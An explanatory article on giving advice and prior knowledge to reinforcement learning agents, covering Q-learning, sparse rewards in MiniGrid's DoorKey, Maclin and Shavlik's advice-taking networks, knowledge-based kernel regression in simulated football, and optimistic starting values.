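# Giving Advice and Prior Knowledge to Reinforcement Learning Agents

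## What is advice to a reinforcement learning agent, and why give it?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error. The program, called the agent, observes its situation, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. Nobody shows it the correct action. Over many attempts, it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Researchers have trained agents this way to play backgammon, schedule lifts and control helicopters.

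In basic reinforcement learning, the agent starts with no knowledge of its task, even when its designers could have told it a good deal. Advice is knowledge about the task that the agent gets from an outside source, in addition to the task's own reward. The adviser may be a person, a hand-written program or another trained model. Advice is usually meant to shorten learning, and sometimes to keep the agent out of danger while it learns.

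### How an agent learns from reward alone

DoorKey is a task in MiniGrid, a collection of simulated grid worlds for testing agents. A wall divides a room in two, and the agent must pick up a key, unlock the door in the wall and walk to a goal square on the far side. It receives a reward of 1 when it reaches the goal and 0 at every other step, even when it picks up the key or opens the door.

The state is the situation in which the agent has to choose an action. Here it consists of the agent's square, the direction it faces, whether it carries the key, and whether the door is open. The agent's actions are to move forward, turn left, turn right, pick something up, drop it, or operate the door. A policy is the rule, often probabilistic, that the agent uses to pick an action in each state. An episode is one attempt, from the start until the agent reaches the goal or a time limit.

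The agent tries to maximise the discounted sum of its rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on the twentieth step is worth 0.9¹⁹, or about 0.14, at the start, so a short route to a reward is worth more than a long one. The value function gives the total discounted reward the agent can expect from each state onwards. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the total it can expect if it takes action a in state s and continues from there.

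An agent with correct Q-values for the best policy could simply take the action with the highest one. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, estimates those values from experience. After each step the agent applies this update:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and a slightly better one that uses r and s′. The learning rate α sets how much of this difference the agent adds to the old estimate.

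Suppose that every Q-value starts at 0, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. By luck the agent ends up next to the goal, facing it, and moves forward. The reward is 1 and the episode ends, so that move's Q-value rises to 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. In the next successful episode the agent takes the same route. The second-to-last move has no reward, but it leads to a state in which some action is worth 0.5, so its Q-value rises to 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.225. After another success, the Q-value of the move before that reaches about 0.10. Each success extends the positive values back by one step, so an agent that repeated the same 20-step route would need 20 successes before its first move had a value above zero.

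In a small room, the agent can keep its Q-values in a table. Larger tasks have too many states for a table, so a function approximator, such as a neural network, estimates the values, even for states the agent has never visited.

The agent also has to explore. If it always took the action that currently looked best, it might never find a better one. A common solution is the ε-greedy rule, where the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε and the best-looking action otherwise. Q-learning with a table provably converges to the correct values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace, but the proof gives no useful limit on how long this takes.

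### Why rare rewards make learning slow

Before its first success, the DoorKey agent wanders without learning which moves are good. Every reward and Q-value is 0, so each update leaves the Q-values at 0.

Wandering works badly in this room because the crucial actions have an effect in very few states, as *Hardness in Markov Decision Processes* (2022) points out. Picking up the key works only in the few states where the agent stands in front of it, and opening the door works only in the one state where the agent holds the key and faces the door. Even there, an agent that chooses evenly among six actions opens the door only one time in six. It may also drop the key on the way. The agent must also complete the stages in order, as *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes, and it gets no reward for completing the early ones.

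*World Model Agents with Change-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2025) attributes MiniGrid's difficulty for traditional algorithms to this sparse reward, which arrives only when the agent completes the task. Papudesi and Huber (2003), in *Learning from Reinforcement and Advice Using Composite Reward Functions*, made the more general point that feedback given only at a goal or subgoal slows learning, and that more continuous feedback can speed it up. Taylor and Stone (2009), in *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, call learning difficult tasks from scratch "often slow or infeasible".

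Yet the agent is missing very little knowledge. *Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks using Behavior Trees* (2026) describes the DoorKey task in one sentence: "use the key to open the door and then get to the goal". An agent that cannot use such a sentence has to discover these steps by accident. The paper also includes a harder version on a 19 by 19 grid, where the key is in one of six rooms and the goal is in another, behind a locked door.

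Learning without advice can be dangerous as well as slow. Unlike a simulated agent, a robot cannot bump into walls for a million steps without harm. In *Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice*, Najar and Chetouani (2021) list both dangerous exploration and slow convergence among the limits of learning alone.

### What counts as advice

The idea of a program that people could improve by talking to it is older than Q-learning. In *Programs with Common Sense*, presented in 1958 and published in 1960, McCarthy proposed an "advice taker" that would draw logical conclusions from sentences and act on them. Its behaviour would be "improvable merely by making statements to it", and the person making the statements would need little or no knowledge of how the program worked. The design involved no rewards, but *Programs with Common Sense* includes an early statement of the sparse-reward problem.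 It says that a learning machine needs some concept of partial success, because clear successes and failures are too rare on hard problems. McCarthy wanted to build a program that could be told things first, and hoped that people might later tell it how to learn from experience. Reinforcement learning researchers worked in the opposite order, adding advice to programs that already learned from experience.

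For the agent in the divided room, advice could take any of these forms:

- a recommended action: "when you face the key, pick it up";
- a forbidden action: "never drop the key before the door is open";
- a preference between actions: "in the first room, turning towards the key is better than turning away";
- a judgement of a state: "holding the key is better than not holding it";
- a partial plan: "key, then door, then goal", with the individual moves left for the agent to work out.

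All of these differ from the task's own reward. The reward defines success, while advice concerns how to reach it and may be mistaken. In a robot navigation task, Papudesi and Huber fixed the task reward in advance and turned the adviser's recommendations into a second, limited reward. Without advice, the simulated robot took the shortest path. After the adviser recommended a particular move, the robot preferred a different path to the same target. So advice can also express a preference for one solution over another, and Papudesi and Huber exempt that kind of advice from their general finding that advice speeds up learning.

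Feedback on past actions is closer to advice, but it judges what the agent has just done ("good") rather than telling it what to do next ("turn left now"). An agent that receives only this feedback must still try actions until it finds the right one. In practice, people also use feedback to give guidance. Najar and Chetouani report experiments by Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal in which people who were given only a way to judge past actions also used it to signal what the agent should do next. Learning improved significantly when the teachers got a separate channel for guidance.

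In a demonstration, the teacher performs the task, for instance by steering a robot's arm through the motion, and the agent learns from the full sequence of states and actions. This requires a teacher who can perform the task with the available controls, whereas an adviser only has to communicate the advice.

Researchers disagree about what counts as advice. Najar and Chetouani include anything a teacher can convey without performing the task, so evaluations of past actions count but demonstrations do not. Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021), in *A Conceptual Framework for Externally-influenced Agents*, start from a wider category, external information, which covers demonstrations, behaviour carried over from earlier tasks and extra rewards from the designer. In their example, someone who eats poisonous berries and falls ill has learned from the environment, while someone whom a friend warned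 beforehand has used external information. Usage varies even more across individual papers, some of which have used "advice" to mean explanations, limits on Q-values or demonstrations. The agents in two papers that both report a gain from advice may therefore have received quite different kinds of information.

Methods also differ in when the advice is given. An adviser can supply everything before training, which Bignold and colleagues call planned assistance. They cite a simulated football experiment in which the defenders began with two rules, to move towards the ball when far from it and to do something with it when near. That team did better than one with no initial knowledge. Interactive assistance is given during learning, in response to what the agent is doing. General rules require more from the adviser in advance, including some knowledge of the agent's sensors and the situations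 it will meet. Commenting during training is easier, but somebody has to keep watching, and the agent has to infer where else each comment applies.

In 1980 Frederick Hayes-Roth, Philip Klahr and David Mostow broke advice-taking into five steps: request the advice, translate it into an internal form, make it usable, merge it with what the program already has, and judge its worth, which matters most when the advice is wrong. Making "pick up the key" usable means deciding which states the phrase covers and which number or rule inside the agent should change.

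### Where advice can enter

A designer can build a rule such as "when you face the key, pick it up" into the agent at several points, each with different consequences.

One place to put advice is the value function. Before training, the designer sets the Q-value of picking up the key to 0.5 and leaves the others at 0. This warm start makes the agent prefer that action from the first episode, and the ordinary update keeps revising the value. If the agent picks up the key and no later action has any value yet, the update cuts 0.5 to 0.25, and the next time to 0.125. Even a correct hint therefore keeps fading until the agent reaches the goal. This is soft advice, because it biases the agent but experience can overrule it.

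The designer could instead add a small reward for picking up the key. But this agent can also drop the key, so it might learn to pick it up and drop it repeatedly to collect the reward. The standard protection is potential-based shaping, which derives the extra rewards from changes in a score for each state.

A lighter intervention changes only how the agent chooses actions, without altering rewards or values. When the agent faces the key, it takes the recommended action, either every time or with a higher probability than it otherwise would. It then learns from the outcome as it would after any other action.

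An action mask is a rule that removes actions from the agent's choice in a given state. When the key is in front of the agent, for example, a mask could remove every action except "pick up". This is hard advice, which the agent cannot overrule. If the rule is wrong, the agent cannot learn this from experience because it never tries the removed actions.

Finally, the designer can split the policy into three parts, one each for fetching the key, opening the door and reaching the goal, and leave the agent to learn the moves within each part.

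The two surveys differ on where advice can be applied. Najar and Chetouani list four places: the reward function, the value function, the policy and the final decision. Bignold and colleagues list three points inside the agent (its reward, its internal processing and its choice of action) and treat reducing the set of available actions as a change to the environment.

### How to measure the benefit

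Taylor and Stone set out the usual measures for transfer learning, in which an agent uses what it learned on one task to learn another. These measures also apply to advice, and each compares learning curves, which plot performance against training time, with and without the help.

Early performance, or jumpstart, is the difference in performance between agents with and without advice at the start of training. Final performance is the level at which the learning curve settles. Time to threshold is the amount of training the agent needs to reach a chosen standard, such as success in 90% of episodes. The area under the curve is the total reward the agent collects during training, so it reflects both a good start and fast learning.

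None of these measures is enough alone. Jumpstart only measures the agent's performance before it has learned anything. Final performance can be hard to observe because an experimenter may not be able to tell whether the curve has levelled off. It also misses differences in speed, since two methods can settle at the same level after very different amounts of training. Time to threshold depends on which threshold the experimenter picks. The area under the curve depends on when the experiment stops. An agent that quickly reaches a decent level has the larger area at first, but a slower learner with a slightly higher plateau overtakes it if training runs long enough.

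Researchers sometimes report the gain in area as a ratio, dividing it by the area without help. If an aided agent collects 1,000 units of reward and an unaided one collects 500, the ratio is 1. Taylor and Stone warn that the ratio changes if the task adds a constant reward to every episode. Over 500 episodes, an extra reward of 1 per episode would raise the totals to 1,500 and 1,000 and lower the ratio to 0.5, even though neither agent behaved differently.

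Advice can also improve one measure while worsening another, especially when it is only partly right. MiniGrid's usual reward for a success after t steps is 1 − 0.9 × t/t_max, where t_max is the step limit. With a limit of 100 steps, a 20-step route earns 0.82 and a 40-step detour earns 0.64. An adviser who knows only the detour can still give the agent an excellent jumpstart, because an unaided agent earns almost nothing at first. The agent may later find the shorter route if the advice is soft, but hard advice keeps it at 0.64. If the experiment stopped early, even the hard advice would look like a clear success.

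In transfer learning, an experimenter must decide whether to count the time the agent spent on the earlier task, and most of the methods that Taylor and Stone surveyed were evaluated without counting it. An experimenter testing advice must likewise decide whether to count the hours a person spends writing rules or watching a screen. Measurements of how much the help improves learning also don't carry over from one task to another. If a method halves the training time in DoorKey, we still know little about what it would do for a walking robot.

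## How can a rule be built into the value function?

In DoorKey, a designer could hint at the right action by setting one Q-value to 0.5, because the agent kept a table with a separate entry for each state and action. A function approximator instead calculates every Q-value from a shared set of weights, so changing one weight alters the values of many states, including some the adviser never thought about. An adviser's rules are also broader than a table entry. For example, "When an enemy is near, move away" applies wherever the walls and other objects are.

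Richard Maclin, Jude Shavlik and their colleagues at the University of Wisconsin worked on this problem from the early 1990s. They first turned each rule into extra parts of a neural network, and later into constraints on a regression, a formula fitted to the agent's experience. Both kinds of advice are soft, meaning that the agent's experience can override them.

### Rules as new units in a neural network

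Maclin and Shavlik (1994), in *Incorporating Advice into Agents That Learn from Reinforcements*, designed an agent that learns while a person watches and occasionally gives it advice, written in a small programming language. Nandivada (2000), in *Artificial Neural Networks (1 of 4)*, a set of lecture slides about the paper, reproduces two examples from a video game. The first is an IF-THEN rule that the agent should move east and then north if an enemy is near to the west and an obstacle is near to the north. The second is a loop. When the agent is surrounded, can push east and has an enemy nearby, it should repeat "push east, move east" until it can no longer push or is no longer surrounded.

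The agent uses Q-learning, and a neural network estimates its Q-values. The network takes inputs that describe what the agent senses and has one output for each action. Each hidden unit between the inputs and outputs computes a weighted sum of its inputs and converts it into an activation between 0 and 1. Maclin and Shavlik add new hidden units that represent the advice.

This step adapts KBANN, a method that Geoffrey Towell developed in a 1991 thesis for turning roughly correct rules into the structure and starting weights of a network. KBANN coped well with errors in the initial rules when Towell tested it on molecular biology problems, according to a summary in the University of Wisconsin Machine Learning Research Group's list of publications.

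A unit in the network can represent a rule. Suppose, for example, that a new unit has a weight of 4 on "enemy near, west" and another 4 on "obstacle near, north", and subtracts 6 from the total. If both conditions hold, the sum is 2, which the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^−sum) converts to an activation of 0.88. If only one holds, the sum is −2 and the activation is 0.12, so the unit works roughly like a logical AND. A link with a weight of 0.5 from this unit to the "move east" output then adds 0.44 to that action's Q-value when both conditions hold, and at most about 0.06 otherwise.

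The second half of the rule, "and then north", requires memory, so the network also receives the agent's last action and the previous activation of the advice units as inputs. If the first new unit was active a step ago and the agent then moved east, a second new unit becomes active and raises the Q-value of moving north. Loops work similarly. After a push, one unit raises the Q-value of moving, and after the move another raises the Q-value of pushing again, as long as the loop's conditions still hold. New advice can also use terms that earlier advice defined.

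Q-learning updates the new units' weights like any others. If moving east in this situation turns out badly, the Q-value was too high, and the update lowers the link's 0.5 weight. This correction applies in every state the rule covers, whereas the agent with a table would have to unlearn the hint separately in each state. The update can also change the rule's conditions, because the new units have links to other inputs. If the advice fails only when a second enemy is waiting to the east, the network can learn that exception and keep the rest of the rule. Maclin and Shavlik leave the last of Hayes-Roth's five steps, judging the advice, mostly to reinforcement learning, although the person watching can also counteract bad advice with new advice.

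### What advice did in a video game

Maclin and Shavlik tested the agent in a game on a 7 by 7 grid (Gustafson, 2000, *Paper Review #5*). The agent collects rewards, avoids obstacles and flees from enemies, which it can also eliminate. It can move or push in four directions, or do nothing. Each episode takes place in a randomly generated environment and ends when an enemy catches the agent or after 500 steps.

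They first trained agents for 1,000 episodes without advice, then gave each one of four sets of advice and trained it for another 2,000. The baseline agents trained for all 3,000 episodes without advice. These are the averages from Nandivada's slides:

| Advice | Total reward | Enemies captured | Rewards collected | Survival time (actions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.32 | 0.15 | 3.09 | 32.7 |
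| SimpleMoves | 1.92 | 0.28 | 3.79 | 39.6 |
| NonLocalMoves | 2.01 | 0.26 | 3.95 | 39.1 |
| ElimEnemies | 1.87 | 0.44 | 3.50 | 38.3 |
| Surrounded | 1.72 | 0.30 | 3.48 | 46.2 |

All four sets of advice raised the total reward by 30% to 52%, and the gains were statistically significant at the 99% level. The other columns show that advice on eliminating enemies almost tripled the number of enemies the agent captured, and advice on being surrounded produced the longest survival. We would not expect each agent to improve most at what its advice covered if the gains came only from larger networks.

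In a second experiment, Maclin and Shavlik gave the advice after 0, 1,000 or 2,000 episodes. According to Nandivada, the agents converged to the same amount of reward in all three cases. An adviser can therefore wait to see what the agent does badly before writing any rules, although an agent that gets good advice at the start has more episodes to benefit from it.

In *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners*, Maclin and Shavlik (1996) also found that a second round of advice could produce further gains, and that their method worked better than a naive way of using the same advice. Maclin's 1995 thesis tested whether it helps an agent to be able to correct the advice it receives. On two simulated tasks, an agent that refined its instructions did better than both an agent without instructions and one that took instructions but didn't refine them.

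### Rules as constraints on a regression

By 2005 the group had replaced the neural network with support-vector regression. In its simplest form, this method describes a state by a list of numbers x, called features, and estimates the value of each action with a linear formula, Q(x) = w·x + b. Here w contains one weight for each feature and b is a constant. The agent takes a set of past states in which it chose the action, estimates a target Q-value for each and looks for the w and b that minimise

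Σ|wⱼ| + ν|b| + C Σ sᵢ

where sᵢ is the size of the error on the i-th example. The first two terms penalise complicated formulas, and the constant C sets how much accuracy counts against simplicity. Everything in this problem is linear, so a standard linear-programming solver can find the best answer.

Olvi Mangasarian, Jude Shavlik and Edward Wild introduced a way to add rules to such a problem in 2004, under the name knowledge-based kernel regression. (A kernel is a measure of similarity between states that lets the same mathematics fit curved functions. The football experiments below used the linear version.) A rule has the form

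Bx ≤ d implies Q(x) ≥ h·x + β.

The left side specifies the states where the advice applies. Each row of the matrix B, together with the matching entry of d, is one condition. The right side sets a minimum Q-value for those states. This minimum can be a constant β or vary with the features through h.

Maclin, Shavlik and colleagues (2005), in *Giving Advice about Preferred Actions to Reinforcement Learners Via Knowledge-Based Kernel Regression*, use an example from simulated football. If the centre of the goal is at most 15 metres away, and the angle between the goal centre, the player and the goalkeeper is at least 25 degrees, then the Q-value of shooting is at least 1. With distance and angle as the only two features, this becomes

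B = [ 1 0 ; 0 −1 ], d = (15, −25), h = (0, 0), β = 1.

The first row means that the distance is at most 15. The second means that minus the angle is at most −25, which is the same as an angle of at least 25. The signs are reversed because every condition has to be written as "at most".

A solver can't use the rule in this form, because the rule makes a demand about infinitely many states. The trick is to replace it with a few conditions on the weights. The rule holds everywhere in its region if there is a list of non-negative numbers u, one for each row of B, such that

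Bᵀu + w − h = 0 and b − β ≥ d·u.

To see why, take any state x with Bx ≤ d. By the first condition, w − h = −Bᵀu, so (w − h)·x = −u·(Bx). Since no entry of u is negative and Bx ≤ d, (w − h)·x is at least −u·d. Adding b − β gives Q(x) − h·x − β ≥ b − β − d·u, and the right side is at least 0 by the second condition. Conversely, if the rule is true throughout its region, and the region contains at least one state, a suitable u exists. The proof uses Motzkin's theorem of the alternative, a standard result about systems of linear inequalities.

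For the football rule, the first condition gives w_distance = −u₁ and w_angle = u₂. So the weight on distance can't be positive and the weight on the angle can't be negative. The second condition becomes

15 w_distance + 25 w_angle + b ≥ 1.

The left side is the Q-value of shooting from exactly 15 metres at exactly 25 degrees, the least favourable state the rule covers. This Q-value must be at least 1, and the Q-value of shooting must never fall as the player gets closer or the angle widens. Together, these conditions guarantee the rule throughout the region.

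If a feature doesn't appear in the rule, its column in B contains only zeros, and with h = 0 the first condition forces its weight to be 0. This is strictly correct, because if the time left in the game had any weight, some extremely large or small time would push the Q-value below 1. But the agent would then have to ignore useful features just because the adviser didn't mention them. The solution is to add the possible range of every feature to B, for example that the time left is between 0 and 10 seconds, so that the rule only has to hold for states that can occur.

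### How experience overrules the rule

So far the rule is a hard constraint on the Q-values. To make it soft, the method adds slack variables, which measure how far the formula departs from the advice. One set, z, loosens the condition on the weights, and a single number, ζ, loosens the condition on the minimum value. The method also adds μ₁ Σ zⱼ + μ₂ ζ to the quantity it minimises, so a solution can break the rule but is penalised for doing so.

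Suppose the current formula has w_distance = −0.04, w_angle = 0.02 and b = 1.1. The value at 15 metres and 25 degrees is −0.6 + 0.5 + 1.1 = 1, exactly what the rule requires. Now suppose shots from there seem to be worth only 0.7, based on the agent's experience. The solver can lower b to 0.8, which breaks the rule by ζ = 0.3. In the 2005 experiments μ₂ started at 100, so this adds a penalty of 30. C was 100 divided by the number of examples, so the penalty for errors was 100 times the average error. Early in training, breaking the rule by 0.3 therefore adds the same penalty as being wrong by 0.3 on every training example, so only very strong evidence can outweigh the advice.

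That balance changes as the agent plays. Maclin and colleagues multiplied both penalties for ignoring the advice by e^(−games/2500), so they fall to 37% of their original size after 2,500 games, 2% after 10,000 and about 0.005% after 25,000. They reasoned that advice is most valuable when the agent has little experience of its own. But the penalties shrink on a fixed schedule, whether the advice is good or bad. If a rule concerns a rare situation, the penalties may become negligible before the agent has seen that situation often enough to learn from it.

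### Why it is easier to state a preference

A person can write "Q(shoot) ≥ 1" only if they know what a Q-value of 1 means. In the 2005 experiment, a goal earned 2 and a missed shot earned 0, with no discounting, so the rule means that the player has at least a 50% chance of scoring. *A Simple and Effective Method for Incorporating Advice into Kernel Methods* (Maclin, Shavlik and colleagues, 2006) gives the same rule with a threshold of 0.9. With that paper's reward of 1 for a goal and 0 for anything else, the rule would mean at least a 90% chance. A football coach might be quite sure that the player should shoot without knowing which number to use.

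Other actions, such as passing, are even harder to value. The value of a pass depends on what the team-mate does next, and therefore on how well the agents currently play, which changes during training. Advice against an action also needs a number, so Maclin and colleagues told the learner that the action's Q-value was below the average in its training data.

Their alternative was to let the adviser compare two actions. The conditions of the rule stay the same, but its conclusion is now "prefer Shoot to Pass", which means

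Bx ≤ d implies Q_p(x) − Q_n(x) ≥ β,

where p is the preferred action and n the other one. The difference between two linear formulas is itself a linear formula, with weights w_p − w_n and constant b_p − b_n. The derivation above therefore works again, with these differences in place of w and b. For the football rule, the advantage of shooting over passing has to be at least β at 15 metres and 25 degrees, and it must not shrink as the player gets closer or the angle widens.

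The solver now has to fit the formulas for all the actions together, because the advice links them. It can satisfy a preference by raising the value of shooting or lowering the value of passing, whichever fits the data better. The adviser still has to supply β, but this only sets a margin between two actions and can be very small (0.01 in the 2006 experiments).

### The BreakAway experiment

Maclin and colleagues tested preferences in BreakAway, a task they built in the RoboCup football simulator. Two attackers try to score against a goalkeeper. A game ends when the attackers score, the goalkeeper gets the ball, the ball goes out of play or 10 seconds pass. Only the attacker with the ball learns. It can pass, shoot, or move towards the goal, away from it, left or right. The other attacker and the goalkeeper follow fixed programs.

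Thirteen features describe each state: distances between players and to parts of the goal, several angles, and the time left. The experimenters divided each feature's range into overlapping intervals and created a yes-or-no feature for each one, so that a linear formula could represent more complicated patterns. The simulator adds noise to what the players see and do. The reward was 2 for a goal, 0 for a missed or blocked shot, and −1 for any other ending. Attackers that choose actions at random score in fewer than 3% of games, so an agent without advice rarely sees a goal at first.

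The experiment compared three learners:

- one without advice;
- one with advice about Q-values, consisting of one rule for each of the six actions;
- one with preferences, which ranked shooting above the other five actions in the situation described above, and passing above the other five when the player was more than 15 metres from goal and had a team-mate closer in, at least 3 metres from the goalkeeper.

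The agents chose the action with the highest Q-value 97.5% of the time and a random action otherwise. After every 100 games, the program fitted new formulas from scratch, using up to 2,000 examples for each action. Half of the examples came evenly from all earlier games, and half came mostly from recent games. Each learner played 25,000 games in each of ten runs.

At the end, the learner with preferences was collecting significantly more reward per game than either of the others (p < 0.001 in both comparisons), so the advice did more than speed up early learning. The penalty for ignoring the advice had almost disappeared by then, so the advice had little direct effect on the Q-values. It probably still helped because it had led the agent to better experience earlier. An agent that shoots at sensible moments scores more often, so it has more goals to learn from when it updates its formulas.

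The experiment is less convincing as a comparison between the two kinds of advice, because they differed in content as well as form. The Q-value rules covered when to move forwards and when not to go left or right, while the preferences covered only when to shoot and when to pass. Maclin and colleagues also tuned C for the learner without advice, reused it for the other two, and did not try different values of μ₁ and μ₂. This was fair to the baseline, but other penalties might have helped the Q-value rules.

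### Constraining examples instead of whole regions

The method that guarantees a rule over a whole region has two drawbacks. It adds many variables to the problem, and the way it relaxes a rule isn't always natural. The slack variables in effect rotate or shift the boundaries of the region where the rule applies. If the football rule is right except when the goalkeeper has come off the line, the agent needs to make an exception for that case, and moving the boundary is a poor way to do that.

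The 2006 method is simpler. It looks for states in the training data that match the rule and adds a constraint for each of them. For a preference, every matching state x gets the constraint

Q_p(x) − Q_n(x) + m ≥ β, with m ≥ 0,

where m is the slack for that state alone. The solver pays a penalty proportional to the average slack over all matching states. It can now ignore the advice in a few states and follow it in the rest.

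The new problem is also smaller. With E training examples, of which M match the rule, a preference adds roughly 2E² non-zero numbers to the old problem and 2EM to the new one. For 1,000 examples and 100 matches, that is 2 million against 200,000. But the rule has no effect unless some examples match it, whereas the older method can use a rule about situations the agent has never met. To handle this, Maclin and colleagues generated random artificial states that satisfied the rule's conditions. These states need no target Q-value, because the rule supplies the constraint.

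Maclin and colleagues first compared the methods on two invented functions whose true values they knew. Some of the advice was wrong for part of the region it covered. Under one rule, the first function was at least 4 whenever four of its inputs were all at least 0.7, but its value is only 3.55 when all four are exactly 0.7. With very few training examples, the older method did poorly, which they attributed to the imperfect advice. The new method could do better, especially with up to five artificial states for each rule.

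The experimenters then returned to BreakAway with three preference rules. The player with the ball should move forwards when far from goal, pass when the team-mate seems to have a good shot, and shoot when close to goal at a good angle. The passing rule included drawing the goalkeeper to the right edge of the goal to open up a chance for the team-mate. The agents played 100 games at random before they received the advice. The experimenters knew the rules were imperfect but did not change them.

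Over ten trials, the new method did significantly better than learning without advice at every check from 1,000 to 5,000 games. The older method did significantly better than learning without advice only up to 3,000 games. The two methods performed about equally overall, but the new one needed about half the computing time. Unlike in 2005, the experimenters tuned the settings of each learner separately, so the learner without advice had its own best value of C.

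The penalty shrank much faster here than in 2005. It began at 100,000 when the agent received the advice, fell to about 12 by game 1,000 and was below 0.001 by game 2,000. The advice again kept helping after the penalty had become negligible. For the older method, though, the difference from agents without advice was no longer significant after 3,000 games. This suggests that those agents were catching up, as we would expect if the advice mainly saved time.

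### Rules from an earlier task

In all these experiments, a person wrote the rules. Lisa Torrey, another member of the Wisconsin group, worked with Walker and colleagues to turn the model an agent had learned in one task into advice for a related task. They transferred knowledge from KeepAway, in which one team tries to keep the ball from the other for as long as possible, to BreakAway.

Linear formulas suit this kind of transfer. If an agent has learned linear formulas for the values of passing and holding the ball, then "passing is worth more than holding" is a linear inequality in the features. This inequality can be the condition of a new rule that concludes "prefer Pass." This would avoid copying the old Q-values, which measured time in possession and would mean nothing in a game about scoring goals.

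The new agent also needs a mapping between the parts of the old task and the parts of the new one. A person supplies it, for example by matching the opponents in KeepAway to the goalkeeper in BreakAway. Some parts of the new task may have no counterpart in the old one. KeepAway has no shooting, for instance, so practice at it can't produce a rule about when to shoot.

In *Skill Acquisition Via Transfer Learning and Advice Taking*, Torrey, Shavlik and colleagues transfer individual skills instead of a whole model. They use inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that separate positive from negative examples. In *Transfer Learning via Advice Taking*, they describe the result as rules for when an action succeeded in the old task. One such rule could be "pass to team-mate T if no opponent is within 5 metres of T". Because T can stand for any team-mate, the rule still makes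 sense when the number of players changes. The person who writes the mapping can also add their own advice, for example to cover a new skill such as shooting.

Transferred rules are especially likely to be imperfect, since they were at best correct for a different task. Soft advice suits them because the new agent can refine or discard the rules as it gains experience. The agent takes them in through the same regression method as before. The adviser has less work, writing only a mapping instead of rules, but the agent has to learn the old task first.

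### What changed with deep networks

Deep neural networks, which have many layers, have since replaced linear formulas and small networks in most difficult reinforcement learning tasks. The region-based method doesn't apply to them because its derivation needs Q to be linear in the features or in a kernel. Its training procedure also scales badly. In the 2005 experiment, the program re-solved the whole problem every 100 games and never used more than 2,000 examples per action. A deep network instead learns through many small updates and may use millions of steps.

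Another, more basic obstacle is that a rule about the distance to the goal needs an input that measures that distance. A deep network that learns from screen pixels has no such input, and nobody knows in advance which of its hidden units, if any, will come to represent the distance. Maclin and Shavlik's original design has the same problem, because it connected the new units to inputs with clear meanings, such as "enemy near, west".

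The 2006 method is easier to adapt because, as Maclin and colleagues noted, it needs only a test for whether a state matches the advice, and a separate program can run that test using information the network doesn't receive. A designer can then add a penalty of max(0, β − Q_p(x) + Q_n(x)) to the network's training objective for every state x that matches. The penalty is zero when the preferred action's value, Q_p(x), exceeds the other action's value, Q_n(x), by at least β, and it grows as the difference falls further below β. Some deep Q-learning methods that learn from demonstrations use a similar margin, with the demonstrator's action as the preferred one. Adding the penalty doesn't guarantee that the rule holds in states between the examples, and a change made to satisfy the rule in one state can disturb the values in others.

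Rules also help train deep agents in other ways. Some systems infer rules from an agent's own fatal mistakes and use them to guide a deep Q-network, much as Torrey's agents learned rules from an earlier game. Others use logical rules to train a network before reinforcement learning begins, which is a form of warm start. The knowledge ends up spread across the network's weights, so no single unit holds the rule as one did in the 1994 network.

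## Can prior knowledge set the agent's starting values?

An agent has a Q-value for every action before it takes its first step, even if its designer never thought about those values. Many programs set them all to 0. In DoorKey, the designer changed one of those zeros to 0.5 so that the agent would prefer to pick up the key. Starting values also affect which actions the agent tries later, so they can speed up or ruin learning even when they contain no knowledge of the task.

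### Values that start too low or too high

*Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* (Rashid, Peng and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with one state and two actions. The left action gives a reward of 0.1 and the right action gives a reward of 1. Both Q-values start at 0, so the agent's first choice is random. If it goes left, with a learning rate of 0.5, the Q-value of left rises to 0.05 while the Q-value of right stays at 0. An agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value will now go left forever. An ε-greedy agent would eventually go right at random, but in a long task it may need many such random choices in a row.

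Now suppose both values start at 2, which is more than either action can earn. Going left lowers the value of left to 1.05, so the agent goes right next. After five tries, the value of right has fallen to 1.03, so the agent tries left once more, which lowers the value of left to 0.575. From then on it always goes right. Starting values above the true ones are called optimistic, and they make the agent try every action. Pessimistic values are below the true ones and can keep the agent from finding the best action.

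Overly optimistic starting values waste time. If both values start at 10, the agent goes left four times instead of twice before it settles on right. *ReversedQ* (2026) describes the same problem in an earlier algorithm, whose starting values were twice the largest reward the agent could still collect. The higher values helped to prove a theoretical guarantee but slowed learning, and halving them had a big effect.

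### Finding a goal for the first time

When the only reward is at the goal, the starting values can determine whether the agent ever reaches it in practice. *Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information* (Koenig, 1997) analyses a row of n states with the goal at the far end. In each state after the first, one action moves the agent forward one state and the other sends it back to the start. The reward is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. As in DoorKey, Q-values that start at 0 stay at 0 until the agent first reaches the goal, so until then it chooses actions at random. On average it needs 3 × 2ⁿ⁻² − 2 actions to get there, which is 766 actions for 10 states, 786,430 for 20 and about 805 million for 30.

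Earlier researchers had concluded that Q-learning needed extra mechanisms to avoid this exponential growth. Koenig and Simmons (1996), in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, proved that a simple change is enough. The designer can start every Q-value at 1, or leave them at 0 and give the agent a reward of −1 for every action. Either way, the values change from the first step. With a starting value of 1 and γ = 0.9, the value of an action that leads to another ordinary state drops to 0.9, so the agent prefers an untried action the next time it is there. The penalty has the same effect because it makes all the true values negative, so a starting value of 0 is optimistic.

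With either change, the number of actions needed to reach the goal grows no faster than n³, even in the worst case. Koenig and Simmons explain why in *Exploration with and without a Map*. There can be about n² actions that lead away from the goal, the agent may have to try each one, and it can take about n steps to get back after each mistake. In the row of six states, their agent needs 21 actions even if it always tries the wrong action first when two look equally good. An agent that chooses at random needs 46 on average. The proofs assume a table of Q-values, a learning rate of 1 and actions whose effects are never random.

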